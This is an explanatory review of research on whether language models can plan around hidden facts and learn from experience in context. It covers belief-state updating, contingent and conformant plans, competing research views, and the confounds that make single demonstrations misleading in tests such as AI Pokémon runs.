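# Whether language models can plan for what they have not observed and learn from experience in context, and how to test it

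## What planning for the unobserved and learning in context mean

Large language models are computer programs that produce text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. People first used them mainly to answer questions and draft prose, but many now run as agents, which take an action, receive the result and continue from there. This work raises two questions on which researchers disagree: whether a language model can plan sensibly around facts and events it has not observed, and whether it can get better at a task through experience that exists only as text in its input, without further training.

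Everything a model uses to solve a problem comes from its weights or its context. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts using an enormous body of text. They normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model can read while it produces its next output, including the instructions, any documents, and the record of earlier steps. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers, and that working also becomes part of the context.

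A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, feeds in observations, keeps notes or history, and carries out actions such as opening a file or pressing a button. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a loop that combines a model with tools, memory and feedback from an environment. A claim that the model has learned must separate what the model did from what the harness did. For example, an agent may avoid repeating a mistake because the harness saved a note about it and later put the note back into the context.

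### Planning problems

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definition of a planning problem, which has five parts: a set of states S, meaning all the configurations the world could be in; a set of actions A; a transition function T, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state; an initial state s₀; and a set of goal states G. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁. It is valid if each action is possible in the state where it is taken and if, starting from s₀ and applying sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) at each step, the final state sₙ is in G. A valid plan may still take far more actions than necessary.

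Language models do not normally receive a problem in this form. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description in ordinary English instead. One of their two test worlds is Coin Collector, a game on a floor plan of nine rooms. The model reads which room it is in, which room holds the coin, and what the two actions (moving and taking) do. The harder version's description leaves out every connection between rooms, so the model can find a doorway only by trying it.

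Their rule for success is common in agent tests. A simulator executes the actions, and the run succeeds if it reaches the goal within a set number of attempts, even if the simulator rejected some actions along the way and the model had to revise its plan. This is a fair way to score an agent, but it means that a successful run can begin with an invalid plan.

### Three senses of "unobserved"

A planner that sees the whole state can in principle plan every move before making the first. In Coin Collector without its connections, the planner sees only part of the state, which is called partial observability. But people also use "unobserved" for things no observation could yet reveal, so it helps to name the different cases.

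A *hidden fact* is already true or false, but the planner has not seen which. Examples are whether a bridge is closed or whether a doorway exists. The planner would find out by looking.

An *open outcome* is one that has not happened yet. Aghzal and colleagues note that in some games built with TextWorld, a toolkit for text adventures, the command to go down works only 75% of the time. Observing more beforehand does not reveal whether it will work. The transition function in such a world gives a probability for each possible next state, and the planner can at best prepare for several of them. A page from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, about a textbook on decisions under uncertainty also lists uncertainty about how others will respond, which for the planner is mostly another open outcome.

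An *unfamiliar kind of event* is one that nothing in training prepared the planner for. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) uses a definition from the US defence research agency DARPA, under which a situation is novel if it violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world. The paper's examples come from Monopoly, where a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two dark blue properties. If Boardwalk turns lime green, a colour no other square has, the owner of either property can build on it without owning the other, because each is now the only one of its colour. If both turn lime green, more of the board looks different but the game plays exactly as before, so the size of the visible change is a poor guide to how much a plan has to change.

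This last sense is hard to test in language models because their training text is so large that experimenters can rarely be sure it lacks a given kind of event. They therefore have to invent a new kind of event or disguise a familiar problem with arbitrary names.

Whether something is a hidden fact or an unfamiliar event also depends on the planner. In a task from *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025), a robot arm's controller adds the same offset to every command, so the arm always lands to one side of its target. A planner that has considered bad calibration can treat the offset as another hidden number to measure. A planner that assumes the controls are accurate is wrong about what its actions do, so any conclusion it draws from a miss may also be wrong.

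### Belief states

How should a planner keep track of hidden facts? The standard answer is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in, given what the planner has observed. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the rule for updating it, which is an application of Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

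b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum over all s gives the probability that the action led to s′, before taking the observation into account. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after landing in s′, so multiplying by it gives more weight to states that fit the observation. The division only rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

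Their example is a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical, and a robot is equally likely to start in any of them. It tries to step east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise moves it west. If a wall blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. After the first step, but before the robot looks, the predicted probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The robot then looks and does not see the goal, which rules out the third square, and rescaling the rest gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it steps east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The probability that the robot is in the easternmost square has risen from a third to nearly three quarters, although no observation identified its square.

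Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a properly computed belief state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future, so a planner that has it can discard the history. They add that the single most probable state is not an adequate substitute, because a planner that keeps only its best guess loses the record of how uncertain that guess was, and so has no reason to check it.

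The formula limits what a planner can learn about unfamiliar events. If the planner gives a possibility zero probability, and no state it does consider leads to that possibility, then no observation can raise the probability above zero. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the hypotheses a planner already has. It does not generate new ones, such as the hypothesis that the controls are off.

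Fang and Ke treat a language-model planner as able to approximate this updating in its reasoning, though nobody explicitly trained it to do so. This is a reasonable way to frame experiments, but they still need to measure whether a given model comes anywhere near the right probabilities.

### Plans for an uncertain world

A planner that doesn't know some of the facts can look for a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal whatever those facts turn out to be. This is called a conformant plan, which *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines as a plan that is valid from every possible initial state. It needs no observations during execution, but often no such plan exists. In *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, Brafman and Shani (2014) use the example of a small grid in which the agent must reach a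 far corner. Only two squares lead to that corner, and one of them contains a monster. Any fixed list of moves fails for at least one of the monster's two possible locations.

If the agent can sense its surroundings, the planner can write a contingent plan, which Brafman and Shani define as a tree. Each node is an action, and each branch leaving it is a possible observation. In their grid, monsters give off a smell in neighbouring squares, so a plan can have the agent stop to smell and then choose its direction based on the result. The tree solves the problem if, for every possible initial state, following the branches that match the observations leads to the goal. The tree can become very large, because ten independent yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations and a full tree may need a branch for each.

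Most practical systems therefore commit to an assumption and replan when it fails. Brafman and Shani's planner picks one of the states it still considers possible, then plans and acts as if its observations will match that state. When an observation contradicts the assumption, the planner discards the states that do not fit, picks another and plans again. Brafman and Shani showed that an idealised version reaches any reachable goal, but only under assumptions about how the problem's states connect. Such assumptions are needed because replanning can repair a mistake only if the goal is still reachable afterwards.

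Huang and colleagues draw a related contrast between language model agents that commit aggressively and those that commit conservatively. An aggressive agent fills in every missing fact with an assumption and plans all the way to the goal. A conservative one relies only on what it has read or observed, so it plans only as far as, for example, the next unexplored room and then looks again. Either kind can finish a task full of hidden facts without writing a branch for any alternative, so success at such tasks is weaker evidence of contingent planning than it seems.

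### A bridge that may be closed

A traveller has to cross a river. The short route costs 10 if its bridge is open, which has a probability of 0.7. If the bridge is closed, the traveller finds out on arrival and has to go round, for a total cost of 30. Another route is always open and costs 16. The traveller can also check the bridge before setting out, which costs 2.

| Plan | Cost if open | Cost if closed | Average cost |
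|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the short route, replan if the bridge is closed | 10 | 30 | 16 |
| Take the sure route | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Check, then choose | 12 | 18 | 13.8 |

Committing averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16, the same as the sure route. Checking first averages 2 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 16 = 13.8. Without the 2 for checking, it would average 11.8, so the information is worth up to 4.2 to this traveller. Checking first is also the only one of the three plans that branches, and the only one that includes a step taken purely to find something out. A planner that treats "probably open" as "open" will never check, because under that assumption there is nothing left to learn.

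Whether the traveller should check depends on the probability p that the bridge is open. Committing costs 30 − 20p on average, and checking costs 18 − 6p. Checking beats the sure route only when p is above one third, and it beats committing only when p is below six sevenths, or about 0.86. At p = 0.9 the traveller should commit without checking, because committing costs 12 on average and checking costs 12.6. An agent that always checks out of habit would still make the right choice at p = 0.7, so only a test that varies the probability or the fee can distinguish habit from planning.

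Now suppose the check is unreliable, and its report is right nine times in ten whether the bridge is open or closed. A report of "open" then raises the probability that the bridge is open from 0.7 to 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.03), about 0.95, and a report of "closed" lowers it to about 0.21. Following the report is still the best plan, but its average cost rises to 14.64, so the check is less valuable than before, though still worth making.

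Researchers call the general version the Canadian traveller problem. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of the Canadian Traveler Problem* (Zarchy, 2017) describes a road map on which the traveller knows each road's probability of being blocked. In the basic problem, the traveller discovers a blockage only on reaching one end of the road. In the variant with sensing, the traveller can also check any road from a distance. Travel and sensing each carry a penalty, and the aim is to keep the total low. Finding the best strategy is computationally intractable in general, even for purpose-built software, so a language model's failure to find it is easier to excuse on a large map than on a map with one bridge.

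### Learning from examples and learning from actions

In-context learning means doing better at a task because of what is in the context, with the weights unchanged. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions. In the supervised version, someone else supplies the examples. The prompt might contain twenty labeled film reviews and one unlabeled review that the model has to label.

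In the other version, which they call in-context reinforcement learning, the model learns from the results of its own actions. Their test is a set of buttons, each of which gives a reward with a fixed probability that the model does not know. The harder setting has five buttons; the best gives a reward 60% of the time and the rest 40%. Pressing one button reveals nothing about the others, so the model's choices determine what data it gets, unlike when it labels reviews. A simple rule is to try each button once and then always press the one with the best average so far, but if the best button happens to give nothing on its first press, the rule may never return to it. Learning from one's own actions therefore needs exploration, which means accepting a lower reward now to find something out, as the traveller does by giving up 2 to check the bridge.

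An agent's score on such a task does not by itself show learning either, because the agent might have done as well from the start. The natural baseline is the same system without access to its earlier experience, and the gain from that experience is the agent's reward minus the baseline's.

### Recognising a task and learning one

A model given examples can still improve in different ways. The simplest is recall, where the model reads that the coin is in the kitchen and repeats this when asked. Beyond recall, *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the examples only show the model which familiar task to do. For instance, a few film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment analysis, which the model learned in training. In task learning, the model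 learns a new mapping from inputs to labels from the examples themselves.

This can be tested precisely, because if a model is only recognising the task, its answer depends on which inputs and labels appear in the examples, not on how they are paired. Pan and colleagues therefore ran one condition with randomly assigned labels, where only recognition can help. In another, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as numbers, assigned them afresh for each prompt, and removed any instruction that revealed the task. Recognising the task is not enough in this second condition, because the model can learn what each symbol stands for only from the pairings.

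They tried this on 16 text classification datasets with three families of models from before mid-2023: GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with larger models or more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, beat chance by around 10 percentage points. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did poorly, while large ones kept improving as they got more examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they did with the true labels in plain English, but the largest LLaMA did worse. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, later found a similar division inside newer models, where some attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position) specialise in picking out the possible labels and others in favouring the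 correct one.

The distinction is real but less clear than the two names suggest. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle arbitrary symbols by matching the pattern to concepts it already has, which would make "learning" an advanced form of recognition. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) argues for something in between. It reports counterexamples both to the idea that models simply select a known task and to the idea that they run a general learning algorithm on the examples. Its evidence favours models combining several tasks known from training into a new one. For a clearer case of learning, *Beyond Prediction* (2026) cites 2022 work by Garg and colleagues, who trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on synthetic data until they could learn unseen linear functions and decision trees from examples in context.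 The architecture is evidently capable of such learning, but those networks were trained for exactly that skill, and a general language model has not necessarily had the same training.

It also matters whether the context states a new rule or the model has to find it. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write material that models could hardly have met in training, such as the legal system of an invented country. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so prior knowledge was not enough. With it, ten leading models available by February 2026 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Most of the contexts state the knowledge or procedure that the model has to apply. On the tasks where it must instead discover a law from data or reason about a simulated environment, the average was 11.8%. The tasks are also long and exacting,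 so a model can fail because of poor instruction-following as easily as because it didn't learn.

Reversal tasks give a clearer sign that a model has grasped a rule as a whole. In the version in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), a participant learns the correct response to each of several stimuli, and then all the correct responses flip without warning. A learner that stores each pairing separately has to get each one wrong before correcting it. A learner that has understood that there are two sets of rules can switch all its responses after a single error, and so answer correctly for stimuli it has not yet seen since the flip. In planning terms, the set of rules in force is a hidden state, and the error is an observation that moves almost all the probability from one state to the other.

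## Three views of what language models can do

Researchers can agree on a model's score and still disagree about how the model achieved it. When an agent completes a task in a partially observed environment, some researchers attribute the success to planning, some attribute it to a close match with something in the training text, and others ask what the harness contributed. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes the planning abilities of language models as contested.

 

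Most of the disagreement is among three views, and one person can hold more than one. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of computer science at Arizona State University, is the best-known defender of the first and proposed the main version of the third.

### Retrieval of patterns from training

Kambhampati's group began testing GPT-3 in the summer of 2022, when most claims that language models could reason still rested on anecdotes. The group used problems like those in planning researchers' competitions, such as Blocks World, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. By 2023, GPT-4 solved about 30% of the Blocks World problems. In a Communications of the ACM column that year, Kambhampati asked whether the improvement came from planning or from better recall.

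Kambhampati argues that learning to predict text does not obviously equip a model to search through possible plans. But the training text contains an enormous number of worked problems, so a model can often answer a new problem by adapting a similar one. A correct answer therefore may not show that the model can plan, just as a good answer to the interview question of why manhole covers are round now mostly shows that the candidate has prepared for it. His group therefore changed the names of the actions and objects and kept the structure of the problems. Ordinary planning programs, which never use the meaning of a name, had no trouble, but GPT-4's performance collapsed. Kambhampati concluded that models do "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they produce something close to what has fitted similar prompts, without working out whether it is correct.

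Kambhampati also offered explanations for results that seemed to contradict his view. Fine-tuning, or further training on solved planning problems, might raise a model's score, but in his view it only gives the model more cases to retrieve. When a person keeps prompting until the plan comes out right, the person may be supplying the judgement. And a plan that nobody carries out, such as a wedding plan, can look complete even though its steps interfere with each other. He grants that models are good at listing the steps a wedding needs, but he doubts that they can arrange the steps so that none of them blocks another, which is the part he calls planning.

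François Chollet, known for the ARC visual puzzles, took a stronger position in 2024. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from that year, describes his view that models only seem to reason because they have seen so many problems to match against, and that making them larger would never enable them to solve novel ones. Its author was undecided, and thought the disguised block problems were harder than they needed to be. In one version an object could "feast" another object, which is unnatural English. Another used random strings as names, which the author thought people too would find almost impossible to follow. In a later note, the author argued that the much better results of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on both ordinary and disguised block problems should shift opinion significantly towards models being capable of general reasoning.

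Kambhampati's own view changed less. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, accept that reasoning models are clearly better, since o1-preview solved just over half of the disguised problems and earlier models had solved almost none. They attribute the improvement to training. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. They argue that this gradually moves the checking into the weights, so the model's first guess is more often right. They call this compiling reasoning into retrieval.

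Experiments can test this account. If it is correct, the training works only when the model already succeeds occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. The benefits should also fade on problems much larger than those used in training. Kambhampati and colleagues report that reasoning models still failed on larger block problems and often answered unsolvable problems with an impossible plan and a false justification for it.

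They also doubt that the long working these models write is a record of how they reach their answers. To test this, they used small models trained to imitate the step-by-step records of a search algorithm, where a program can check every step. A significant fraction of the models' records contained steps that the algorithm would not allow, though some of these still ended in the right answer. This is good evidence that a model can reach a correct answer through invalid steps, but it comes from small specialised models and may not apply to large ones. Quanta Magazine reported that the group presented a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning urging researchers to stop treating such working as thinking. Kambhampati also gave an invited talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, at a planning workshop in July 2026.

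Kambhampati has changed his view of what models can solve much more than his view of how they solve it. His revised view is harder to refute. If training can turn any checkable skill into retrieval, success on a familiar type of problem no longer counts against the view, and only success on problems unlike those used in training would. Outsiders rarely know which problems were used. The outline of an April 2026 interview with him, Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*, lists this gap among its topics. The 2025 paper leaves open whether reasoning models have moved beyond retrieval.

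### Abilities that are real and growing

People who hold the second view can point to a long record of failed predictions. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that some in the field argued as late as 2020 that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Planning research shows a similar pattern. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) argue that the newest models overturn earlier findings that models could not plan. A 2026 version of the paper reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more of their competition-style problems than the best conventional planner.

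To support their case, they generated new problems, had a separate program validate every plan, and repeated the test with random strings in place of all names. Some valid plans had several hundred steps, which is hard to explain as recall of a stored answer. They also read Gemini's working. In Blocks World, Gemini often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known strategy that works for any number of blocks.

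The model may have retrieved the strategy, as the retrieval view suggests, but carrying out a remembered strategy correctly for hundreds of steps is already much of what people want from a planner. Whether the model is retrieving or planning matters more when no remembered strategy fits. These experiments also do not test planning with hidden facts, because each problem states everything the planner needs to know. Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners typically solve such problems within seconds on a single processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips.

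Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, whose argument appears in the 2024 essay, think that models still fail at many long tasks because they are not reliable enough at each step. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 15-step task only 46% of the time, if errors are independent and it cannot correct them. At 99% per step, it will succeed 86% of the time. If they are right, a small improvement in the model can look like a sudden new ability, and an earlier failure is weak evidence of what the next model will do.

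A theoretical result shows that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can in principle carry out general reasoning, so the architecture does not rule it out. The essay rightly adds that this doesn't show that training on text produces such reasoning.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) is one of the clearest statements of the second view as it applies to learning. It presents language models as in-context reinforcement learners. After each attempt at a problem, the harness adds the attempt and a numerical score to the context, with no advice in words, and prompts the model to try again. In one version, the harness alternates between prompting for something different from all earlier attempts and prompting for the best answer the model can give based on them. In the other, the model chooses which of the two to do.

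One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and scored them by rating, after each step, how likely the remaining numbers were to make 24. After 50 attempts per problem, the alternating version had solved 90% of 100 problems, and the version that left the choice to the model 84%. Repeated sampling without memory of earlier attempts reached 49%, even though the researchers used the true answer to pick its best attempt. Self-Refine, a method in which the model writes criticism of its own work, reached 47%.

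Song and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Performance dropped when they set every score to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context. The model also did clearly worse when asked only for different answers, without scores, so variety alone cannot explain the gain. In another test, the model wrote abstracts for papers that came out after its training ended, and each attempt was scored on its overlap with the real abstract. The model's score kept improving over 200 rounds, while the methods it was compared with levelled off. The model could not have memorised those abstracts, so it must have used the scores to get closer to them.

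This is strong evidence that models can use feedback in their context. It is weaker evidence of learning in the everyday sense, because the model retries the same problem, and improving one answer is different from learning something that helps with the next problem. The scoring method's advantage over other methods is also less consistent for a reasoning model. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode reached 80% with the scoring method and 83% with Self-Refine.

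### Useful models that need outside structure

The third view is that models are useful but need other components around them. Kambhampati's proposal, LLM-Modulo, pairs the model with external checkers. The model proposes a plan, and a verifier uses a formal description of what each action requires and changes to check whether every step is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal. If the plan fails, the system sends the error back to the model, which tries again. The system outputs only plans that pass, so any plan it outputs is correct according to that description, but it may stop without finding one.

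Kambhampati argues against having a model check its own plans, because a model that retrieves a plausible plan may equally retrieve a plausible verdict on it. People assume that checking is easier than solving, which is true of many computational problems when a program actually works through them. He also has models draft the description of the actions, and people correct the draft before planning starts.

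Kambhampati has kept the proposal as models have improved. He and his colleagues now describe reasoning models as "better generators" and report that putting o1 inside the loop raised its accuracy further. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, June 2026) argues for using the model at an earlier stage, to write a solver for a whole family of problems. People can verify the solver once and then run it with little or no further use of the model, which also answers the complaint about cost.

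But a verifier only checks a plan against the facts it has, so it is not enough when relevant facts are hidden. In the traveller example, a verifier whose description lists the bridge as open will approve the short route. If the description allows for a closed bridge, the verifier can confirm that each of the three plans gets the traveller across, but it cannot determine which is cheapest on average without the probabilities and costs.

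Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, propose a program that keeps the belief state outside the model, updates it with Bayes' rule, and shows the model only the resulting probabilities. They acknowledge that a text log of actions and observations contains all the information, but argue that it is no substitute because the model has to work out the probabilities again each time it reads the log. Two logs that justify the same beliefs can also lead the model to different actions because they are worded or ordered differently.

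They tested this on a standard problem with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. The player can give up 1 point to listen, which identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Acting on a single reading loses an average of 6.5 points (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5). A second reading that agrees with the first raises the probability of choosing the safe door to about 97% and the average return to about 6.7 points, before subtracting the points given up to listen. GPT-4o always opened a door after one reading, both when it saw only the latest observation and when it kept a description of its beliefs in words. It won 32 of 40 games under each condition. When it had the calculated probabilities, it listened again before acting in many games and won 38 of 40.

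The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In a separate run of the same set-up, the agent won 21 of 25 games (84%), close to the result without the program. On a second task, attacking a small computer network, the differences in reward were too uncertain to rank the methods. Chattopadhayay and Halder never ran an agent that reads the full text log, so they have not tested their central claim. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and a newer model might listen twice without help. Finally, someone has to give the program the possible states and their probabilities, so it cannot help with an event that nobody thought to include.

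Another proposal is to give the system an executable world model, a program that computes what each action would do. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting text does not force a model to keep an accurate account of how the world changes, so its errors build up over a long task. They use the same arithmetic as Douglas and Bricken but attribute the problem to how models are trained, so greater scale may not fix it. They wrote a game's rules in plain English, turned them into a simulator, and trained agents inside it. Those agents won about 79% of games, compared with 11% for language models. The comparison heavily favours the agents, because they had practised the game and the language models had not. A fairer test would compare a language model that has access to the simulator with the same model given only the rules.

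### Whether learning needs new weights

The last kind of outside structure would change the model itself. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability by default, because nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless the harness saves it. The dispute is about whether saved text is enough for continual learning.

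Sceptics think that a network trained by imitation could copy how a skilled player plays, but not the process of becoming skilled at something new. Suppose we train a network to predict every move of a program that is learning a video game from scratch. The program improves by adjusting its own weights, perhaps millions of times. The network's weights are fixed once its training ends, so to keep imitating the program, the network would have to reproduce the effect of all those adjustments in its temporary internal activity.

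The sceptics also propose a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context. They predict that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. To understand eigenvectors, it first has to understand matrices and how to multiply them. If none of this is in its weights, it has to rebuild the whole chain of ideas in every pass.

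Defenders reply that a model can work out an explanation over many passes, write it into the context, and start from there next time. Sceptics answer that the explanation is only more text, like another page of a textbook, and that the model lacks the understanding needed to read it. Defenders respond that training with rewards could teach a model to write explanations it can use quickly, and to try a different one when the first doesn't help. They concede that current models are poor at this.

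Nobody seems to have run the linear algebra experiment, and less drastic tests leave the question largely open. The low scores that Dou and colleagues found on material new to the models fit the sceptics' prediction, but there were other reasons for those models to fail. The sceptics' main obstacle, the fixed number of layers, also has little to do with imitation, because a model trained with rewards has the same number of layers. If writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit, it does so however the model was trained.

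A more practical reply is that good notes may be enough for most jobs, even if the sceptics are right about new concepts. Suppose a model can read a million tokens (the pieces of text it processes) and needs half of that for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of notes from each, its notes will fill the other half in 50 days. By then, a newer model may be available to take over the notes and shorten them. The model can also store longer records on disk and look them up. The difficult part is deciding what to write, because the model has to judge what information a later run will lack.

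These two positions conflict less than they appear to. Notes can record a company's preferences or the cause of a recurring fault, and most work consists of applying familiar concepts to facts like these. The sceptics' argument is about concepts that are missing from the weights. How much this matters in practice depends on how often a job requires such concepts, and a test can measure that only if it separates new facts from new concepts.

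### What each view predicts

Proponents of these views have stated only some of the predictions below, and the rest follow from their arguments. All three views are consistent with a capable model succeeding at a familiar task with a good harness, so that result doesn't help distinguish them. The third view covers several proposals, and evidence for using a verifier may not show whether learning requires new weights.

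| Question | Mostly retrieval | Real and growing abilities | Outside structure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do unfamiliar names hurt? | Yes, and most when the structure of the problem is unfamiliar too | A little, and less with each generation of models | They hurt the first proposal, but a verifier can catch the errors |
| Do plans allow for hidden facts? | They follow the typical case, even when the stated odds make it a poor bet | They branch when that pays, and change when the odds change | Unreliably from a text log, better with calculated probabilities |
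| Do models seek information? | When similar situations in training included a check, whatever it costs | When the information is worth more than it costs | Too little or at the wrong time, unless a program tracks what is uncertain |
| Does experience help? | On repeated or familiar problems, but hardly with new rules | Yes, and lessons carry over to new problems | With facts and procedures, if the notes are good; new concepts may need new weights |
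| How much depends on the harness? | A great deal, where it supplies the checking or the answers | Less as models improve | A great deal, even for the best models |

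## Why single demonstrations mislead

A demonstration shows that a system produced a result at least once, but not whether it did so by planning or learning. Other causes, called confounds, can often produce the same result. Each common confound has a control, a change to the test that removes the confound or at least makes it visible.

### Answers the model already had

One of ChatGPT's puzzle answers looks like excellent planning under uncertainty. In the puzzle, one of three switches controls a bulb upstairs, and the player must find out which one in a single trip upstairs. ChatGPT suggested leaving the first switch on for a while, turning it off, turning on the second and going upstairs. If the bulb is lit, the second switch controls it. If it is dark but warm, the first does, and if it is dark and cold, the third does. This is a contingent plan, and it includes an action (warming the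 bulb) whose only purpose is to produce information.

But Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why* notes that the magazine had suggested this same reasoning in 2014. This is contamination, meaning that test problems or close copies of them are in the training data. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that ChatGPT may already have had the answer. He also treats every correct answer as proof that the logic was in the training data, but a correct answer alone doesn't establish its source.

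A better test changes the problem so that the published answer stops working. If the bulb is an LED that stays cool, touching it won't show whether it was recently on, and a model that still recommends touching it is probably repeating the old solution. Experimenters can also write new problems after a model's training has ended, or disguise the names in old ones.

### Help from outside

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A psychologist found that the horse was reacting to its questioners' tiny, unconscious movements. Kambhampati's Communications of the ACM column applies the name to cases where someone who knows the right answer keeps prompting a model until it gets there, whether or not they mean to steer it. If a question has four possible answers and the person asks "are you sure?" after every wrong one, a model that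 never repeats a guess will be right by the fourth attempt, and it will look as if it had carefully reconsidered.

Kambhampati asks whether a person or a program writes the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only urge the model to think harder. His own control replaces the person with an external verifier, but the verifier still signals when to stop, and its error messages may narrow down the answer. A fair comparison therefore gives the same stop signal to a system that only guesses. Song and colleagues came close to this in the Game of 24, where they let repeated sampling benefit from the true answer. Their method should be compared with that baseline rather than with the score for a single guess. A test of whether a model can recognise a correct answer has to let the model decide when to stop.

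People can also steer a system by changing its software. In September 2026, a program called Jev finished Pokémon Red, a 1990s video game in which the player explores a map, collects creatures and battles "gym leaders" for badges. Jev is not a language model and only picks from a list of options. According to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, Claude Opus 5 read the game log and rewrote the options when Jev got stuck, and the developer also used tips from viewers. The changelog for the harness, the software connecting Jev to the game, had 474 entries, most of which described a failure and the change made in response. Another developer first let Jev choose the buttons directly, and that version never left the starting town.

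By the end of the first run, the list of options contained much of the knowledge needed to win. To find out what Jev contributes, the developer would have to stop changing the harness and run it again from the beginning, ideally comparing the result with that of a program that picks options at random.

### Selection, luck and order

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. A model that solves it nine times in ten has the same chance of failing at least once in 20. If an admirer of the first model posts a success and a critic of the second posts a failure, both transcripts are genuine, but readers would conclude that the worse model is better.

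Long tasks also vary a great deal from run to run. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the opening part of Pokémon Emerald. With the same harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 6 hours 25 minutes on its fastest run and 20 hours 45 minutes on its slowest. Fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting them all controls for this variation. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games, averages scores over three runs. GPT-4o scored 38.9 on Pokémon Red from text alone and 41.7 when it also saw the screen, but the standard deviations were 9.6 and 8.3, so these runs give no real evidence that seeing the screen helped. Three runs are very few, and a later section works out how many a test needs.

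A system can also succeed by trying everything. Near the end of Pokémon Red, the player has to push boulders onto switches in a cave called Victory Road. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an account of the Claude runs by people who followed them, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved the first of these puzzles by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. Later puzzles had more possibilities, and it stayed in the cave for months. A clip that ended after the first puzzle would have looked like a success at spatial reasoning. Testers can tell spatial reasoning from blind search by comparing the number of actions taken with the number a blind search would need, or by using a puzzle too large for blind search.

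The order of the problems can create a false impression of learning. Claude Opus 4.5 needed just over 50,000 steps to get through one building in Pokémon Red, where each step is one round of reasoning and action. The next major obstacle took about 8,000 steps, and the one after that 112,000. An observer who saw only the first two might have concluded that the model was learning quickly, and one who saw only the last two that it was getting worse. The step counts don't support either conclusion, because the obstacles were different. Experimenters can control for this by shuffling the order of the problems between runs, or by giving the same problems to a copy of the system without access to its earlier experience.

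### Faulty answer keys and model judges

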